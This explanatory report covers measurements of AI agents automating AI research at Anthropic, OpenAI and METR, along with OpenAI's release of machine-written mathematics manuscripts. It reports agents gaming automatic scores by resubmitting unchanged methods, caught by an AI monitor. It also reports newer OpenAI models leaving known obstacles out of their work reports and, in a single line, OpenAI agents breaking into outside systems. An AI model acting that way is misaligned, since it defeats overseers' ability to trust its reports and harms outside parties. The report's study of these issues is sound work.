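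For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents reduced the problems but did not eliminate them, and in one set of tests on giving in to users, they closed less than 30% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose their own methods. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

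Chen and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed random errors in their scores, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have adjusted the method and tried again.

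Testing whether collaboration is stable means comparing the same agents with and without a person, and another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to this. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so a human's idea of where to start seems to add little on this kind of problem. But the researchers gave no advice once a run had begun, and all the agents had read the same literature, which contains many human ideas. People also chose the behaviours and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep doing so while agents search for methods.

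Even automatic scoring needs some protection against cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Their AI monitor found these cases, but they warn that an agent more determined to raise its score might be harder to catch.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A computer can check a mathematical proof if it is written in a suitable formal language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing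 AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). The rest depend on people reading the argument. If the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, a Lean check is very strong evidence that the result is correct. But it can't establish that the result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

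Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

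Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more favourable, finding that the ones he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians. Proofs that take three hours to produce and weeks to understand pile up for review, like the pull requests at the company that doubled its output. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a much smaller release, staff had helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean.

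Judging which results matter still takes a mathematician. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). All 30 were among the 722 that OpenAI had considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model proposed some of the problems itself, because the problems are so specific or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, so that others can calculate its success rate.

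### When a score can replace judgement

Agents did well in these cases when a program could score the result without a person, and people's judgement mattered most when it couldn't. A simple calculation suggests why. If each idea independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent's ideas work 2% of the time and an experienced researcher's work 20% of the time.

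| Ideas tried | Agent, 2% each | Researcher, 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |
| 150 | 95% | nearly 100% |

With five tries each, the researcher is almost seven times as likely to succeed as the agent. If the agent can make 150 tries while the researcher makes five, the agent is more likely to succeed despite its much worse judgement. Chen and colleagues' agents were roughly in this position, and they weren't especially imaginative. On the problem of giving in to users, 98% of their methods were variations on the same basic approach.

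The calculation assumes that somebody or something can recognise a success, which was the difficulty with the two NeurIPS questions. The AI reviewers gave verdicts without a person's help, but the subagent always returned some form of rejection, so the agents got little sense of whether they were getting closer. The calculation also assumes that each trial takes little time and compute. Even with a perfect measure of success, a laboratory can't try 150 versions of a training run that takes weeks, so good judgement about which version to run first remains valuable.

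Nobody has given agents the same research question with and without an automatic score, so other differences between the projects may explain part of the result. For example, training a small model to behave better is probably easier than writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

People may also be poor judges of some research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, because both people and agents may miss errors in convincing results. If so, a person would add less than the argument from judgement assumes, and a laboratory could wrongly conclude that a system was safe.

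### Can models learn judgement?

Judgement won't keep people involved for long if models can learn it, and researchers have started to measure how close models are to doing so. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in choosing which literature to cite and 18% in matching the published ideas. They could identify the topics and methods a field was working on, but rarely proposed the specific approaches researchers later pursued.

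This is decent evidence that models don't yet think about research as people do, but weaker evidence that their ideas are worse, because a brilliant proposal would count as a miss if nobody pursued it in 2026, and a bad one could count as a match if it was fashionable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* and found that one older model, Qwen2.5, beat both GPT-4.1 and a newer Qwen model. Qwen2.5's forecasts were also broader, which makes them easier to match with some later paper, but Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from that.

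A more direct test is to ask a model which of two ideas will work better and compare its answer with the experimental results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on pairs of ideas whose benchmark results were already known. The trained models predicted the winner better than much larger frontier models did, and some of the skill carried over to other fields. At least part of research judgement is therefore learnable. A model like this would raise p in the table above, and it would help most when experiments are expensive.

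But the training relied on benchmark results, so it taught judgement where a score already existed. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked the judgement to recognise that their evidence was too weak, that one criticism mattered more than 20 others, and that they should start again. Such decisions are harder to train on because few records exist of how they turned out.

AI reviewers could supply the missing score if they were reliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that a trustworthy automatic judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their reviewing subagent correctly rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so it may reject everything. An easy way to find out would be to give it the human authors' papers as well, without saying who wrote them.

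## OpenAI's measurements of its own research

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole projects with almost no supervision, whereas researchers inside an AI laboratory mostly give agents smaller tasks and are around to help. OpenAI has published two reports on how this works in its own research organisation, on 6 September and 18 November 2026.

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled person several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An agent could meet the definition of an intern without finishing any long task alone, so the announcement is weak evidence about how much people are still needed. The success rates in the two reports are better evidence.

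### How OpenAI scores a task

METR writes its test tasks in advance, along with a program that scores them, but OpenAI has to score ordinary work, which has no such program. In the September report it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether the researcher's agent succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, which is also an estimate, apparently made by the classifier. If the classifier estimates three hours for a task that would take a person 90 minutes, an easier task counts towards the success rate for harder ones.

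The September results left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is usually clear whether a training run started, but much less clear whether an agent drew the right conclusion from an experiment, so the missing tasks probably include a lot of the work that depends on judgement.

In the September report, a task could also count as a success if a person had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An intervention could be a one-line answer to a question or an hour of repairs, and both were counted the same way.

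OpenAI changed its method for the November report and gave success rates for agents working on their own, so the results of the two reports can't be combined into one series.

### What agents finished alone

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for users). The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's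 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents do worst at some kinds of programming, which is a little surprising because programs can check code automatically. But inference code has to be fast and correct on a large shared system, and passing a few tests doesn't show that. Monitoring a run mostly means noticing when something looks wrong.

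Researchers can gain from giving agents tasks that the agents will probably fail. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and it takes half an hour to brief the agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a chance of success p, the researcher's expected time in minutes is

30 + (1 − p) × 180

At March's success rate of 23%, this comes to about 169 minutes, a saving of 11. At October's 46%, it is about 127 minutes, a saving of 53. Doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times as large, which may partly explain why researchers' use of agents has grown so much faster than the success rate. The calculation assumes the researcher notices every failure, and a missed one could easily waste more time than the agent saved.

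OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The effect could be large. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and inference code tasks, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved at either kind of work. The September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs between January and August.

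The mix of tasks could also hide improvement, because researchers who trust agents more may give them vaguer or harder tasks of the same estimated length. Infobae's account doesn't suggest that OpenAI knows which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by testing each new model on a fixed set of past requests, with the code as it was at the time. Until then, the rise at both task lengths is decent evidence that agents improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

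### How long a task agents finish reliably

In September OpenAI published monthly success rates for January to July. Naam read them as showing that the tasks agents could finish reliably stayed short throughout. Since the rates included tasks where a person had stepped in, the tasks agents could reliably finish unaided must have been even shorter. He based his later figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes at 80% success, on the November data.

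This can be true even though the success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours. METR assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. One can apply this to OpenAI's figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. In October the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer, a fall of 0.46 per doubling. A 50% success rate corresponds to log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches at about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which requires halving the task length about three more times.

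| Task length at which agents succeed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% length doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks, while the 80% length hardly changed. October's figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he also adjusted for requests that no agent could have fulfilled. Two points are very few for a curve, and changing October's 35% by one percentage point moves the 80% length to 13 or 20 minutes. The estimate therefore supports Naam's claim that the length is short, but it can't establish how fast the length is growing.

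Some failures on short tasks probably have nothing to do with the length of the task. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous, or a tool the agent needs may be broken. If 10% of requests are impossible for such reasons, an agent has to succeed at about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A new colleague would ask what an ambiguous request meant, but an agent that has to ask is no longer working unaided.

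The two lengths matter for different decisions. A researcher can accept a success rate well below 50% when delegating a task, as the calculation above showed, but needs a rate far above 80% to use the result without checking it. Agents can therefore be very useful for tasks that take a person hours, even though somebody still has to check nearly everything they return.

### Sixteen agents at once

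Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) for every workday of human labour. In October they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to the November report.

The 3.1 and 5.7 figures aren't directly comparable because people don't work every calendar day. If 5.7 is an average and researchers work five days a week, it equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

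An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work. Agents finish some tasks much faster than people, and they spend other hours on work nobody would have done by hand, such as watching a training run all night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace. Spending has grown just as quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, when the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day.

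By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, whereas the developers interviewed at Microsoft typically ran three. On the face of it, this is good evidence against the claim that people can't coordinate many agents.

However, these figures overstate how many agents a person directs because of how OpenAI counts them. In the September report, OpenAI counted each researcher's peak for the day, including subagents, which other agents start. A researcher who starts one agent that starts three more therefore counts as running four. Average use was more modest. In October, the daily total of 5.7 agent-workdays came to about 46 hours of running time, or an average of 1.9 agents running at any moment over 24 hours.

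When someone starts one agent and lets it manage 15 others, the first agent coordinates the rest by handing out the work and collecting the results, as the planners did at Cursor. OpenAI's figures therefore fit a weaker form of the coordination argument, in which people are too slow to direct many agents personally and agents take over that job. The figures don't support the further claim that people then have nothing left to do, because somebody still chose what the first agent should work on.

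The number of agents a researcher can supervise also depends on the kind of work. Monitoring and technical help were two of the uses that grew most between January and August. A researcher with eight training runs can give each its own monitoring agent, and the agents need little coordination with one another. When one reports a fault, the researcher can look at that run alone. In the fan-out formula's terms, each agent runs for a long time and needs little attention. Sixteen agents building connected parts of one system would need far more coordination, and such work is closer to the infrastructure and inference work where agents still fail most often.

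Researchers probably wouldn't keep starting more agents if the extra ones were useless, although they presumably don't pay for them. A better test would compare the same researcher's results on days with three agents and days with 16. If the success rate, or the share of mistakes the researcher catches, falls as agents are added, the researcher's attention is the limit. OpenAI could run this comparison on the records it already keeps.

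Agents have also replaced some of the communication between people. The number of new posts has fallen in the internal channel where OpenAI researchers ask other teams for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. Researchers get answers sooner from agents, but the other teams may hear less about what is going wrong.

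### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas in its two newest flagship models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every idea they named as central. Models helped only to implement those ideas. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

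For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers working on safety monitoring and post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves, credited people with every idea they named for both models.

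These reports come from a small number of researchers recalling their own work. Credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide, and researchers may well remember their own part best. Still, their reports about pretraining changed between two releases a little over two months apart, in the direction one would expect if agents were beginning to contribute ideas.

In the September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research task, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning was a minimal share of the text. That share may understate the agents' influence, because a decision takes few words. An agent can write 2,000 lines of code and then recommend in one sentence that the researcher abandon the experiment.

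Researchers said that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling it up. TechRadar also reports that agents have weaknesses in planning experiments and in code quality, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction. Review matters most just before scaling, because a bad idea wastes far more resources in a large training run than in a small experiment.

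One pretraining researcher thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. This is one person's expectation, and the other researchers commented on what agents can do now. But agents had just begun to contribute ideas in pretraining, so this researcher's view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

Human effort at OpenAI has moved towards safety. The workweeks that the company documented for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who changed areas. Growth sped up after OpenAI's own agents broke into outside systems in July. At least for now, more capable agents have created some new work for people.

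### Has research become faster?

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would imply that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, making each person 1.67 times as productive. This probably overstates even the gain that staff perceive, since the six would also share the computing power of ten.

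People can also misjudge their own productivity. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Agents are much better now, and OpenAI's researchers use them daily, so the same mistake seems much less likely. But the survey still measures how much people value agents, and they might value them partly for sparing them tedious work.

Counts of activity are even less reliable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December, but this appears to measure how much text the employee's agents produce, not how much research gets done. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

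A better measure is whether the models improve faster. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is about 17%, and the two indexes use different benchmarks, so it could easily mean nothing. It is also too early to see much of the effect of agents, because their use rose sharply in the summer of 2026 and a model released in November depends partly on research done before that summer.

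Amdahl's law would also predict a small change in the speed of progress if agents took over only some of the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may become more important too. If so, neither the summer's surge in agent use nor the current success rates would speed up research to the same degree.

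### The self-improvement rating

OpenAI separately assesses whether a model is capable enough at AI research to need extra safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models on several risks, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three models reached the High level on that risk. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it.

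The High threshold is well short of a model improving itself without people. The April 2025 version of the framework describes it as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. In an internal OpenAI poll on nearly the same comparison, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The definition concerns how much a model helps a researcher, so a model could be rated High while researchers remain essential.

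The tests behind the rating mostly have clear scores. In one, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and must find the cause. In others, it must speed up a calculation on an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, or compete on machine-learning problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the tests are comprehensive, though he thinks they are good enough when combined with the company's own experience using the model. He notes a huge jump on the small language model test, and that Sol and Astra are very close on OpenAI's capabilities index even though only one of them reached High. None of the tests appears to measure whether a model can choose a research direction.

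According to the system card, OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. This makes it harder to supervise many agents, because a researcher running 16 of them has to rely largely on their reports to decide which work to check, and an unreported obstacle is hard to notice without reading the work itself.

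## Anthropic's research and METR's outside assessment

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has measured its own research. It also let METR study its internal data and reach independent conclusions, but then removed much of METR's evidence from the public version.

### How much Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The Decoder reported the share as over 90%. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. That tracing misses some of Claude's code, and some of the rest is in automatically generated files, so people write less than a fifth of the merged code by hand.

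The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimates from the increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

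A common economic model shows how eight times the code could mean about twice the research. Suppose a researcher's output is

C^α × R^(1 − α)

where C is code, R is all other research work and α is the share of time spent on coding. In this model, researchers keep dividing their time in the same way when coding gets faster, so C rises eightfold, R stays the same and output rises by 8^α. If coding takes a third of their time, output doubles. If half the new code is padding, C rises only fourfold in real terms, and output rises by about 1.6 times. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code.

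Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. Human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the company that doubled its output. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so AI review adds something to human review. The test can't show whether AI review could replace human review, because it includes none of the bugs that people caught.

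One employee described a drawback that these figures don't measure. On days when everything breaks, they wrote, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic said in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

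To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, a model about five months newer, 64% of the time.

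These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers take a detour at a share q of all their decisions. Mythos Preview would win more than half of all comparisons only if

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

which requires q to be above 68%. Researchers are probably not off course at two-thirds of their decisions, so on this evidence they still chose better than Claude overall. Anthropic could replace this estimate with a measurement by repeating the test on randomly chosen moments.

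The result also suggests that a researcher and Claude could do better together than either could alone, because each sometimes proposes the better step. But the researcher would have to recognise that step without knowing how the session will end, which the judge in this test knew.

### Three possible futures

Anthropic describes three ways AI development could go.

- Progress stalls, perhaps because good judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data, or because chips and energy run short. Today's models still spread through the economy.
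- AI does most of the development, while people set research directions and judge the results.
- AI systems design and build their own successors, and the supply of computing power largely sets the pace.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is probably heading for the future in which people still set directions. That collaboration would be stable if human direction kept improving the results, but people would do very little of the work. Anthropic says a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times per person. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain requires the work that stays human to take at most 1% of the original time, and a thousandfold gain at most 0.1%. People would have to give up nearly all code review and most decisions about individual experiments.

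If AI builds its own successors, Anthropic expects people to move towards oversight and verification. People would therefore be involved both in that future and in one where they set directions. The difference would be whether AI development still benefited from their choices about where to go next.

Anthropic also argues that research judgement may matter less than its defenders think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The argument is reasonable for fixing things, but somebody still has to choose what to scale up, and a bad choice can waste a large training run. OpenAI's researchers said they checked agents' work most closely at this stage.

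### Who leads the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research. The index grades work by level, and at level AL4 Claude "leads" the work while people supervise. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If those models consistently overrate Claude, the 26% is too high, but the same bias in both months wouldn't by itself produce such a large increase. The cut-off between levels could also exaggerate the increase. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could move a lot of them past the cut-off at once. Having people rate a sample of tasks without knowing which month each came from would help to check both problems.

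"Leads" also doesn't specify how much the supervisor contributes. Someone who changes a project's direction once in three days may have done almost none of the work and still saved the project. The index is good evidence that people's share of the work is shrinking quickly, but weaker evidence that their contribution is shrinking as quickly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of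 its models for the work. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

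Anthropic could redact METR's evidence but couldn't change its conclusions, so those conclusions are more credible than a company's own claims. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

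Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. This counts in the assessment's favour, because the evidence that changed their minds was presumably persuasive. But that evidence is hidden, so outsiders can't check whether it should have persuaded them.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on it before and after October 2025.

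| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of method. Brinsa reports that the result depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to how much the benchmarks can establish.

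The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations, and METR doesn't choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look larger than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic's models alone is probably more informative.

Unreleased models account for some of the acceleration. Three of the models METR included finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5, a public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to these newer models. The newer models also make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a one-time jump.

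METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence it couldn't publish, and the team wasn't unanimous. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to this limit, or to reasons Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates appear to have risen further recently.

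### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

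The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the same calculation gives about 1.2, and if it is 3 times, about 2.1.

These figures measure the increase since an earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. The benefit compared with having no AI is therefore probably somewhat larger, but the comparison can't show how much.

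One researcher also told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If each idea has a 20% chance of working, trying ten instead of two raises the chance of at least one success from 36% to 89%. If each has a 2% chance, the same increase raises it only from 4% to 18%. Agents that carry out experiments quickly are therefore much more useful to someone who chooses ideas well, as one would expect in a good collaboration.

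### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff who answered informal Slack polls put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

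They voted with emoji, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. But even a correct answer would be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company, because people's own work is only part of what produces a better model. Suppose a share h of the original research time doesn't speed up at all, such as waiting for training runs, and AI makes the rest 12 times faster. The whole process is then twice as fast if

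1/(h + (1 − h)/12) = 2

which gives h ≈ 45%. With that share, going from 6 times to 12 times at one's own work raises the overall pace only from 1.8 to 2.0, and infinitely productive staff would raise it to only 2.2.

A fixed share that large would soon stop further acceleration. METR didn't see signs of a serious limit on the next 12 months of progress, which makes it more likely that staff overestimated their gains or that more research brings diminishing returns. METR expected diminishing returns before it began the assessment, which is one reason it thought a marked acceleration would be surprising.

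METR isn't confident that there are no bottlenecks. It considered algorithms, data, and the computing power needed for training and experiments, and its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how close any of these limits might be.

### Assistance more than autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing on its own. METR concludes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But researchers described "signs of life", and METR thinks fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon.

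METR's conclusion is compatible with an index in which Claude leads 26% of the work, because the two cover different things and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people did most of the thinking about the few decisions that matter most for a new model. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account, crediting people with nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

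METR's finding rests partly on interviews in which researchers described their own importance. They may have overrated it, but Anthropic's staff also made very generous claims for AI in the Slack polls, so they don't seem reluctant to give it credit. METR also had Anthropic's internal documents on autonomous contributions.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace also matters for how the company reports its risks. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in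 the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

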